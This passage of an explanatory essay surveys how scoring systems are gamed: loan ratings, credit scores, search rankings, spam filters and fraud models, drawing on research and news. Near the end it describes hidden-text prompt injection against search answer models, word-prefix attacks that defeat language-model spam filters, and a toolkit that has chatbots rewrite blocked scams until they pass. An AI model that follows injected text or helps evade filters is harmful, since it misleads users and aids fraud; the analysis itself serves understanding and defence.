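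The default rates also suggest gaming. Among loans that just passed at a rating of 11, 7.8 percent of those with one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 10.1 percent of those with more than two. Under the earlier threshold, the figures for loans that just passed were 7.1 and 12.2 percent. At ratings further from the threshold, the number of attempts made no significant difference. If officers had been correcting errors, the later ratings should have been more accurate, but the first rating predicted default and the change from first to last did not.

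Officers changed the information they could alter without being caught. Adding income requires a document, but leaving off a debt does not, and it was reductions in debts and expenses that were associated with more defaults. The score from the outside credit bureau did not change significantly between attempts, because officers had no control over it. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, for whom the bank could rely more on its own account records. The bank checked a random sample of documents afterwards, but this evidently did not deter all officers.

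Berg, Puri and Rocholl report in the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020) that manipulation was widespread among officers and that those with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Letting officers use their judgement might not have prevented this, because the bank paid them to make loans but they did not bear the losses. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a lender that introduced similar incentives for officers who did influence approvals. When it switched them from a fixed salary to pay by volume, they made 31 percent more loans and the default rate rose by 28 percent.

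### Lenders who choose by what buyers can see

A score can also lose its meaning without anyone changing a feature. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. The investors saw a borrower's credit score and a few other facts about the loan. The lender often knew more, for example that the borrower's job was insecure, but this information was not in the data and did not affect the price investors paid.

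Suppose that among borrowers with a credit score of 680, 5 percent of those with secure jobs default, compared with 15 percent of those with insecure jobs. A lender that keeps its loans accepts only the first group, so a model fitted to its records will predict a 5 percent default rate at 680. A lender that sells its loans has little reason to reject the second group. If it lends to equal numbers of both, 10 percent will default, twice the rate the model predicts, even though every score is correct and nobody lied on an application.

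In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) found that as securitisation of subprime mortgages increased between 1997 and 2006, the interest rate on a loan became a worse guide to whether the borrower would default. A model fitted to years with little securitisation underpredicted defaults in years with a lot, and its errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most. A general downturn alone would not concentrate errors among those borrowers, though it probably increased the total error. Default models have also failed in periods with hardly any private securitisation.

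This is harder to fix than piggybacking. A scorer that discovers rented accounts can give them less weight, but reweighting cannot recover information that the lender never passed on. Retraining on the newer loans would correct the average, but lenders would then charge secure and insecure borrowers the same.

### What people do when they see their scores

Knowing their credit scores helped people in one large experiment, although the evidence so far might suggest that the less they know, the better. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) studied more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, working with a lender that messaged a randomly chosen group to say they could look up their FICO scores on its website. Those who got the messages made fewer late payments and ended up with higher scores than the rest. In a survey, they were also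 less likely to overestimate their scores, so some may have learned that their credit was worse than they thought.

Paying on time is improvement, at least while it lasts, because lenders want the score to predict it. It is also the most heavily weighted category and one of the hardest to fake, so a borrower who wants a better score but can't spare 1,000 dollars may find paying on time the easiest way to get one. However, the messages told people their score but not how to game it. The experiment also can't rule out that borrowers with more money at stake, such as people about to apply for a mortgage, would respond by renting an account.

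Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, has gone further and introduced a score with published criteria. Signs that Germans are gaming it would include a cluster of people just above the scores at which lenders offer better terms, like the one below Colombia's poverty threshold, or a higher default rate than before among people with the same score. A rise in the average score would not be enough evidence, since the student borrowers' scores rose too.

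## How are search rankings gamed?

Pages near the top of a search engine's results get far more visitors than those at the bottom, so a shop can gain customers by moving up the list without improving anything it sells. The shop's owner also has more control over the features used to rank its page than a borrower has over those used to calculate a credit score, because the owner writes the page, while lenders supply most of the information in a credit file.

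In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a ranking as a combination of relevance and importance. Relevance is how well a page's words match the query, and importance is how popular the page is on the web as a whole, which search engines often judge by the links to it. They call gaming these rankings "web spamming" and define it as any deliberate action meant to make a page seem more relevant or important than its true value justifies. Search companies have revised their rules many times in response, and site owners have adapted to the new rules.

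### Repeated words

The oldest method is to repeat the words people search for. A standard measure of relevance multiplies a word's frequency on a page by its rarity in the whole collection. In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, a frequency of 0.2. The word appears in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, so its rarity is 40/4 = 10 and the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the owner adds the word six more times, the frequency rises to 12/36 and the score to 3.3, although the page contains no more information about apples.

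Other owners add a huge number of different words to a page, sometimes a whole dictionary, so that it matches many queries. This works best for rare queries, because few honest pages compete for them.

Filling a page with repeated words can manipulate its ranking, but it normally also puts readers off. Spammers avoid this by hiding the words, for example in white text on a white background. They can also use cloaking, which means sending one version of a page to the search engine and another to human visitors.

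Search engines responded by giving less weight to the features that were easiest to change. For example, web pages can include a list of keywords in their code that visitors don't see. Site owners abused these lists so heavily that search engines gave them little weight or ignored them. This removed the reason to fake the lists but also made honest lists useless.

### How PageRank counts links

Links seemed harder to fake because other people usually create them. PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed, treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as

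r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N,

where r(p) is the score of page p, the sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to, and N is the number of pages on the web. The usual value of α is 0.85. Each page thus passes on 85 percent of its score, split equally among the pages it links to, and all pages share the other 15 percent of the total equally.

Suppose the web has only four pages. A newspaper and a library link to each other, and a blog and a shop link to the newspaper. No page links to the blog or the shop, so each gets just its equal share of the 15 percent, which is 3.75 percent of the total score. The newspaper gets the same share plus 85 percent of the other three pages' combined score, and ends up with 48 percent.

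The shop's owner now creates six new pages that link to the shop. The shop's score rises to about 9 percent, while the blog's falls to 1.5 percent because ten pages now share the 15 percent. But the shop still passes most of its score to the newspaper. If the owner replaces the link to the newspaper with links to the six new pages, those pages pass most of that score back to the shop. The shop's score then rises to 33 percent, more than twice the newspaper's.

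| Page | Share of score at first | With six new pages | When the shop links only to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 48.0% | 42.6% | 14.6% |
| Library | 44.5% | 37.7% | 13.9% |
| Blog | 3.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Shop | 3.8% | 9.2% | 33.0% |
| Six new pages together | – | 9.0% | 37.0% |

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call such a group of pages a spam farm. They report that a structure like the one in the last column gives the target page the highest score possible with a given number of pages. On the real web, six pages would make almost no difference to the newspaper, but the target's score grows roughly in proportion to the size of the farm. By the same calculation, a page with 1,000 supporting pages scores about 3,000 times as much as a page with no links to it, however large the rest of the web is.

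PageRank became easier to exploit as domain names and web hosting got cheaper, even where its formula stayed the same. According to Gyöngyi and colleagues, people originally considered it highly resistant to spam because it measures importance across the whole web, so a few local changes have little effect. But this offers little protection against someone who can afford thousands of pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina write that large spam farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier and became very common when the cost of domains and hosting fell.

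Spammers can also get links from pages they don't own. Some post them in blog comments or trade them with other spammers. Others publish something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, and hide links to the target page in it, so that honest people who link to the manual raise the target's score too. Spammers also buy expired domain names, since links to the old site remain after it closes. For example, a casino's website may take over a school's old domain and keep the links that other sites made to the school.

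Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also collect early estimates of how common web spam was. Spam made up 8.1 percent and 6.9 percent of pages in two samples from 2002 and 2003, and 18 percent of sites (135 of 748) in a third sample from August 2003. From the three samples, they estimate that 10 to 15 percent of the web's content was spam. The third sample deliberately included many sites with high PageRank, a tiny minority of all sites, so the 18 percent is more relevant to what people saw in their search results and isn't an estimate for the web as a whole.

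### Starting from trusted sites

PageRank divides 15 percent of the total score equally among all pages, so a spammer can gain by making more pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed a defence called TrustRank, which gives this share only to a small set of sites that a person has checked. Scores then flow along links as in PageRank. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam.

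If the newspaper is the only trusted page in the example, it gets 54 percent of the trust and the library gets 46 percent. The shop gets none, however many pages its owner adds. But neither the newspaper nor the library links to the blog, so it gets none either. TrustRank therefore can't distinguish an honest page that nobody has noticed from a spam farm.

This rule is also vulnerable to a single bad link. Suppose the shop's owner posts a link to the shop in the comments on the newspaper's page. The newspaper now passes half of its outgoing trust to the shop, and the farm keeps that trust circulating. The shop ends up with 36 percent and the newspaper with 23 percent. A real newspaper has many more links, so each one would pass on much less trust. Still, the rule makes links from trusted sites more valuable to spammers.

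Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They wanted trusted sites that linked, directly or through others, to much of the web. Their first list of candidates contained a lot of spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory, with all its links, to make their own sites look useful or attract links. The researchers filtered the list, examined 1,250 sites by hand and chose 178, accepting only sites with a clearly identifiable organisation behind them, such as a university, government body or company.

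They then divided all the sites into 20 groups in order of PageRank, so that each group held 5 percent of the total score. The first group contained 86 sites and the second 665. Almost 20 percent of the sites they sampled from the second group were spam. When they ordered the sites by TrustRank instead, with as many sites in each group as before, they found virtually no spam in the top five groups.

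One of the researchers judged which sites were spam, which could have biased the result, though he had watched experts at work and tried to apply their methods. More than a third of all sites had no links from other sites, so TrustRank could not rank them. The spammers had built their sites to exploit other rules, so the test shows how well TrustRank detected existing spam, but not how well it would have worked after spammers began seeking links from trusted sites.

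### Mass-produced pages

Spammers also gain by producing pages in bulk. Some early spammers copied news articles and inserted search terms at random, or combined sentences from several sources. By January 2011, users were complaining that spam filled the first page of Google's results. In a blog post, Dash (2011) collected several of these complaints, including one that compared Google to a field with only one crop, where a parasite adapted to that crop can do great damage. If people used several different search engines, spammers would have to do more work to adapt to each one.

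Much of the money comes from affiliate links, which pay a website a commission when a visitor follows one and buys something. The commission does not depend on whether the advice was good. A site with many affiliate links can earn a lot if it reaches the top of Google's results (Fortune, 2024). Search-engine optimisation (SEO), the business of improving search rankings, was worth 76 billion dollars in 2023.

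In March 2024, Google (2024) announced a policy against what it calls scaled content abuse, along with policies on expired domains and on pages that exploit another site's reputation. Google now defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users, "no matter how it's created". Its examples include pages written with generative AI and pages stitched together from other websites. The rule still allows companies to use AI to write useful pages. It is harder to avoid by changing methods, such as paying people to write the pages instead of using AI, but somebody has to judge what the pages are for and whether they are useful.

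#### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues measured how much of this material reaches search results. They searched for the "best" product in 7,392 categories, from headphones to anvils, and recorded the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. After a first round in August 2022, they repeated the searches about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, which shows them without identifying the user to Google.

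For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that covers 200 million popular web pages and ranks them with a simple formula based on the words they contain.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classified as reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| Whole collection behind ChatNoir | 2% | 7% |

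The commercial search engines returned more affiliate pages than ChatNoir, but they also returned more reviews, which were what the searches were meant to find. If affiliate pages had increased in line with reviews, they would have made up about 25 percent of Google's results and 27 percent of Bing's. By this rough calculation, the additional reviews explain most of the gap between Google and ChatNoir but less than half of the gap between Bing and ChatNoir. Spammers may also have paid more attention to Google and Bing because ranking highly on a research engine earns them no money.

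Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, on average, and their text was longer and more repetitive. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was almost perfect, but the averages were taken over many thousands of pages, and the number of links couldn't predict an individual page's rank. Repetition is also a weak sign of poor quality. Bevendorff and colleagues measured it partly by dividing the number of different words on a page by the total number of words, a ratio that tends to fall as a text gets longer, even if the text is good.

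Search engines and spammers appear to be in a continuing contest. In the Google results with the most affiliate links, the number of those links dropped sharply after updates in August and September 2022, and by less after updates in February and April 2023. Several spam sites vanished after the first two updates. Affiliate pages gradually made a partial recovery between updates, but Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the beginning. Bing's worst results improved even more between February and August 2023, but they had been much worse to begin with.

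Google's updates may not have caused all of these changes, because a spam site might have disappeared for other reasons. The study also covers only product reviews in English, where the commercial motive is unusually strong. An affiliate link doesn't prove that a page is spam, since a magazine that tests headphones carefully may earn commissions too. The two researchers who classified the most common sites by hand sometimes disagreed about which were magazines, low-effort review sites or spam.

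### Optimisation or spam?

The definition of web spam has been controversial since researchers first tried to write one. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina count as spam any action meant to raise a page's ranking without improving its true value. They accept that some optimisers help people write clear, well-structured pages, but say most engage in spamming. When their paper appeared, Search Engine Roundtable asked in *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004) whether putting a relevant keyword in a page's title or removing unnecessary codes from its address would count as spam.

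Such changes may help the search engine identify a page's subject without altering the page's content. A page about second-hand bicycles titled only "Welcome" probably ranks too low in searches for them. Adding "second-hand bicycles" to the title corrects that mistake, much as coaching does for the qualified applicant who would otherwise miss the college's threshold. Adding the same words to the title of a page about casinos would create a mistake, because that page would rank too high in the same searches.

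Search engine optimisation is too common to treat as misconduct in itself. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80 percent of web pages use some form of it. They also cite a study of medical websites in which users thought the more optimised pages showed less expertise, though the study did not measure the accuracy of the medical advice.

Search companies can also use rankings to encourage real improvement. Google began giving a small advantage to sites with encrypted connections in 2014, and in 2015 it began favouring pages that work well on phones when people search from a phone. A site that adopts encryption only to rank higher still protects its visitors from eavesdropping. But a fraudulent shop can also encrypt its connection without improving its products.

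Google allows a company to pay another site for a link as an advertisement if the site marks the link in the page's code, which tells Google not to count it in rankings. Google treats paying for an unmarked link to raise a ranking as link spam. The two links look the same to readers, but only the unmarked one can raise the company's ranking.

### Borrowed reputation

Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on the same site. This is reasonable when a newspaper publishes its own articles, but the newspaper can also let an outside company publish casino reviews there, and these may rank much higher than they would on their own site. The search industry calls this "parasite SEO". The casino company benefits from the newspaper's record of journalism, much as someone who piggybacks on a stranger's credit card benefits from the stranger's record of punctual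 payments.

Google's site reputation abuse policy, from March 2024, was meant to stop this. If Google's staff judge that a section of a site breaks the policy, they can take a "manual action", which lowers that section in search results or removes it. Some publishers may try to avoid the penalty by moving the section elsewhere. Google warned in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that moving it within the same domain might count as an attempt to get round the policy and lead to wider penalties.

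Publishers objected because many earn money from such partnerships, for instance by hosting discount coupons. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained that the policy was reducing its revenue, according to The Current. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) explains that the law requires Google to give publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission thought the policy affected a "common and legitimate" way for publishers to make money. Google called the investigation "misguided" and "without merit".

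Google could have faced a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. By May 2026 it had offered to change how it applied the policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026). Google then announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from August 30 manual actions under the policy would no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those searches, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site so that, over time, it ranks independently. The old penalties still apply elsewhere, so a page's ranking can depend on where the search is made.

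Separation removes the advantage a page gets from its host site, while demotion also pushes the page below where it would otherwise rank (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*). Suppose a casino review would score 40 on a site of its own and 70 on a newspaper's site. Demotion might reduce its score to 10, whereas separation would return it to 40. If Google detects half of such reviews, their average score with demotion is 40, so the casino company gains nothing by using the newspaper's site. With separation, the average is 55, so the company still gains.

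However, demotion does more harm than separation when Google makes a mistake. If the newspaper's own editors work on the reviews and make them worth the full 70, the section loses 60 points when it is wrongly demoted and 30 when it is wrongly separated. The European rule therefore deters abuse less but also harms innocent publishers less. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often Google's staff misjudge a page.

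The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed what it called the repeal of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers" and said it would monitor the new one. Google called the change an adjustment and said it still worried that too broad a reading of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

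Google has also published more detailed criteria for its reviewers, who look at whether a section matches the rest of the site in design and quality, whether it is clear who wrote it and who is responsible for it, and whether the same text appears on other sites. No single criterion is decisive. A coupon section that a newspaper helps to edit and links to from its home page is probably acceptable, but a business magazine probably shouldn't host an anonymous article about cannabis oil that was copied from a marketplace and is unrelated to the rest of the magazine.

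A publisher could meet some of these criteria with little effort, such as by using the same typeface or putting an editor's name on the page. Writing original reviews takes more work and would often improve them. The policy will encourage improvement only if reviewers give enough weight to the criteria that are hard to fake.

### Answers written by language models

Search engines now also use language models to write answers from web pages. A site owner may no longer need readers to click on a link, as long as the answer includes the owner's claim. Google's spam policies, which used to be about rankings, now also ban attempts to manipulate these answers.

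Summaries written by models could make some old methods more effective. Someone who sees ten links can notice that three of the sites look alike and ignore them. In a summary of the ten pages, the same three sites may look like independent sources that agree, and the reader may never visit any of them. Hidden text could also matter in a new way, because a model may read words that a human visitor can't see. If the model follows instructions in that text, this is prompt injection rather than an attempt to look relevant.

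Most of the techniques on Google's list, including hidden text, cloaking, paid links and copied pages, are much older than these answers. A company that wants a model to recommend its headphones can still start by publishing many web pages that praise them.

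## How do spam filters and fraud models hold up when people adapt?

A spammer can reword a blocked message and send it again the same day, whereas a borrower may have to wait years for a late payment to disappear from a credit file. How well spam filters and fraud models hold up therefore depends as much on how quickly their owners can change them as on how good they are at first.

### Filters that count words

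Many early statistical filters used naive Bayes, a method named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It starts with the odds that any message is spam and adjusts them for each word in the message:

odds of spam = (share of email that is spam ÷ share that is legitimate) × (share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate email containing it), with the last factor repeated for every word.

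Statisticians call the method naive because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words such as "credit" and "card" often appear together. Here are four words with invented frequencies.

| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate email containing it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 10% | 1% | × 10 |
| claim | 8% | 2% | × 4 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | ÷ 4 |
| Thursday | 3% | 6% | ÷ 2 |

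Suppose half of all email is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1, and the filter blocks any message with odds above 9 to 1. A message with the words "prize" and "claim" has odds of 40 to 1, a 98 percent probability of being spam, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the odds fall to 10 to 1. If the spammer also adds "Thursday", they fall to 5 to 1, or 83 percent, and the message gets through.

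This is gaming because the message still offers the same fake prize. It works because the filter adds up evidence for and against the message being spam, and the sender controls both. The sender can't remove "prize" without spoiling the offer, but can add innocent words with almost no effect on it.

### The spammer as an opponent

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the filter and the spammer as players in a game. The spammer makes the least burdensome set of changes that will get a message through, and makes none if the burden would outweigh the value of delivery. The filter's designer works out these changes in advance. When an innocent-looking message arrives, the improved filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer would have changed into it and counts their probability as evidence of spam.

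One test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while an improved filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

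These results are probably close to the best case. The designer knew how much each change would burden the spammer, and the spammer knew the ordinary filter's exact probabilities but did not expect the improved filter. The designer also built the improved filter on the assumption that spammers disguise their messages whenever doing so benefits them, so a spammer who sent the original message might have had a better chance of getting through.

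Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter adapt to each other repeatedly, and neither settled on a fixed strategy. Once the spammer had added an innocent word to many messages, the retrained filter associated that word with spam. The spammer then stopped using it, the next filter treated it as innocent again, and the spammer went back to it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much as a college that keeps retraining can cycle between thresholds.

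### How many innocent words are enough?

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured the problem on real email. Users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had volunteered to label some of their messages as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 of these messages and tested them on 10,000 later ones. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes.

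Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because spammers had already done this so often. Adding words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam was a much better way to get past the filter. Spammers who could send test messages to the filter and see which ones it blocked needed even fewer words.

| What the spammer had to go on | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
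|---|---|---|
| Public texts and old spam | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The more accurate filter was easier to beat once the spammer could test it, because it gave a few words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek made its weights smaller, a spammer needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Even smaller weights might have made it harder to beat while letting more ordinary spam through.

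Sending test messages is part of the effort of manipulating a filter. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 of them may be reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million people. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages could be too many.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. Before retraining, adding words to spam messages cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63 and almost 100 percent. Once retrained on examples of such messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the added words in the new test messages came from the same lists as those in the training examples. Retraining therefore defeated a list the spammer had already used, but a new list might have worked until the next retraining. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's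 owner can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

### Why most spam stayed out

A few dozen words could defeat these filters, but email remained usable. Besides a message's words, large email providers consider the sender's reputation, meaning how recipients have reacted to earlier messages from the same source, and check whether the message really comes from the domain it names. Google advises bulk senders to keep complaints below 0.1 percent of messages and to avoid reaching 0.3 percent, according to Leave Me Alone, a company that sells tools for managing email.

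A good reputation is much harder to fake than friendly wording, because building one takes time and a lot of email that people want. Spammers can instead try to send their email through a service that already has a good reputation. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a false payment reminder that criminals sent through Amazon's email service in August 2026 and that many filters let through. The email passed the check on the sender's domain and had no attachment to scan. Its link led to a page that collected information about the visitor's browser before sending the visitor on, which made the destination hard for automatic scanners to find.

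Users also supply new labels by reporting spam. Google has trained a language model on spam and phishing, which is email that tries to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The model reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam every day as before and helps Gmail block 20 percent more spam, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024). Google also reports that 63 percent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so a list of yesterday's documents would miss most of today's.

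But attackers can corrupt a filter that learns from incoming mail. In 2008 Nelson reported that an attacker who controlled just 1 percent of the training messages could make a statistical filter unusable. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the retrained filter then blocks legitimate email that contains them. An attacker who knew enough about a particular email could keep it out of the victim's inbox 90 percent of the time. A provider that retrains every day therefore has to check where its training messages come from.

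A filter can make spam unprofitable without blocking all of it. Suppose sending a million messages costs 20 dollars, and one in every 100,000 that arrive leads to a sale worth 25 dollars. Without a filter, the spammer takes in 250 dollars. If a filter blocks 95 percent of the messages, the expected income falls to 12.50 dollars, which is less than the cost of sending them. But if each success is worth 5,000 dollars, as it may be when a criminal gets into a bank account, the 5 percent that arrive bring in 2,500 dollars. To make those messages unprofitable, the filter would have to let far fewer through.

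### What the companies' figures leave out

Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and stops nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. If 10 million a minute is 99.9 percent of the total, about 14 million messages a day get through, or roughly one a day for every 170 of Gmail's more than 2.5 billion users.

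To calculate the percentage of bad messages it blocks, a provider needs to know how many got through, and it learns of those mainly when somebody notices them. Suppose it blocks 999 messages and a user reports one more. The provider can say it stopped 99.9 percent. If another 100 fraudulent messages arrived that nobody recognised, it actually stopped about 91 percent.

Trends in user reports have the same problem. Google said in *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024) that users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. The filters may well have improved, but reports would also fall if scams became harder to recognise.

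Outside tests avoid this because the testers know which messages are bad. In Răileanu and Luca's test, for example, Bitdefender GravityZone Premium caught 99.994 percent of spam and 99.97 percent of phishing without blocking any legitimate email. But the makers of half the products took part privately, and makers of weak products have more reason to do so.

A much smaller test gave very different results. Teesside University reports that researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by the language model GPT-4 to accounts with three large providers. Yahoo blocked 90 percent of them, while Gmail let through 86 percent and Outlook 96 percent. Yahoo also marked 58 to 66 percent of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so it caught more phishing partly by being stricter with all senders.

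These figures don't necessarily contradict Google's. Most spam belongs to huge campaigns that soon attract complaints, so a percentage of all spam mostly reflects how well a filter catches those campaigns. A few dozen new emails from a source with no bad record are much harder to recognise, and 63 emails are too few to judge how each provider performs in general. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about academic phishing research, where many proposed detectors achieve near-perfect accuracy even though malicious email remains an unsolved problem in practice.

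### Spam written by AI

AI now writes a large share of spam. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with the security company Barracuda to examine malicious and unwanted emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. They checked their detection methods on emails that people had almost certainly written, because the emails predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By April 2025, AI had written about 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

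Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those written by people, but were no more urgent in tone. Senders also seemed to use AI to reword the same message and see which version worked best. Barracuda had detected all the emails in the study, so the results can't show whether AI-written spam gets past filters more often. According to Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025), Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, did not think AI-written spam was a worry as long as it remained text. That seems reasonable for mass advertising, where rewording was already easy and better grammar doesn't improve a sender's reputation.

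Targeted phishing is more worrying, because people used to have to spend time writing a convincing message to each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups. The link was clicked by 12 percent of those who received a generic email. For personalised emails, the rate was 54 percent for both human experts and a fully automated AI system, and 56 percent for AI with some human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study can't rule out a moderate difference between AI and the experts.

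*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a larger experiment with 7,700 participants, also found that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. It made no difference whether people or AI had written the generic emails used for comparison. The increase came from information about the recipient, which the system had found by searching the web for their email address.

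Defenders can use the same models. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected phishing with 97.25 percent accuracy in a set of 381 emails and raised no false alarms. But nobody had rewritten those emails to deceive that model, and a filter that is accurate on ordinary messages can fail on adapted ones. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built on two older language models. The filters were mostly 98 to 99 percent accurate on ordinary email, but when the researchers put certain words at the start of the spam messages, the filters failed to flag any of them.

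Criminals are using similar methods. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that contained harmless text hidden from the recipient, and Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes the same technique in emails from March 2024 to July 2025. A filter that analyses only what the recipient can see would ignore the hidden text but still process any innocent words the sender left visible. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a phishing toolkit that automates trial and error by testing messages against spam filters and having AI rewrite the blocked ones until they get through.

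### Deposits just below 10,000 dollars

Some fraud checks are as simple as the window tax. Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars so that the authorities can look for the proceeds of crime and untaxed income. A customer with 27,000 dollars can stay below the threshold by depositing 9,000 on each of three days. This games the rule because it changes neither the total nor where the money came from.

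In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report, even if the depositor earned the money honestly. Banks also add up a customer's cash deposits over a day and must report suspicious patterns below the threshold. This makes splitting riskier, but someone now has to judge the customer's intentions. A restaurant that takes in 9,000 dollars every weekend can look much like a criminal splitting a larger sum.

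### Card fraud is rare and the labels come late

Banks score card payments with models that combine many features, such as the amount, the time, the shop and the customer's usual spending. If the score is high, the bank may phone the customer or refuse the payment. The threshold is secret, but a thief who tries a stolen card learns something from each refusal, as a spammer does from each blocked test message.

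Fraud is rare, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model. If 1,000 out of a million payments are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9 percent accurate but catches no fraud. Suppose a better model catches 800 of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest payments, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 14 percent of the payments it flags are fraudulent. If the bank lowers the threshold to catch more fraud, it will probably annoy many more honest customers for each extra fraud it stops.

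The bank also learns late about the fraud it missed. A cardholder may not notice a strange payment until the monthly statement arrives, and the dispute then takes more time. Until then, the bank's records show the payment as legitimate. If the bank retrains its model on last week's payments, it may train the model to treat the newest kind of fraud as normal. Small fraudulent payments that no cardholder questions stay recorded as legitimate, so a bank that says it catches 80 percent of fraud can only mean 80 percent of the fraud it knows about.

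Blocked payments cause a different problem, because nobody sees how they would have turned out. The customer may confirm that a payment was genuine, but a bank that hears nothing can't be sure it stopped a thief. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, the next model will be trained to repeat the old one's false alarms. But if it leaves blocked payments out, the training data will contain few examples of any kind of fraud the old model almost always blocked, and the new model may let that fraud through again.

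A bank could estimate how often its refusals are right by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally block. In the example above, the model flags 5,795 payments. If the bank approved one in a hundred, it would let through about 58, of which about eight would be fraudulent. At 200 dollars per fraudulent payment, the experiment would cost about 1,600 dollars. Each of the 58 would represent a hundred flagged payments in the estimate.

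### How quickly does a model go out of date?

Dalvi and colleagues name fraud detection among the fields where a classifier's performance can fall quickly after it is deployed. Fraudsters learn to avoid the actions that gave them away, so the owner has to keep rebuilding the model. Ordinary change also makes models worse, for instance when customers start to shop online more. But fraudsters shift towards whatever the current model misses, so a method that allows only for gradual change will not be enough.

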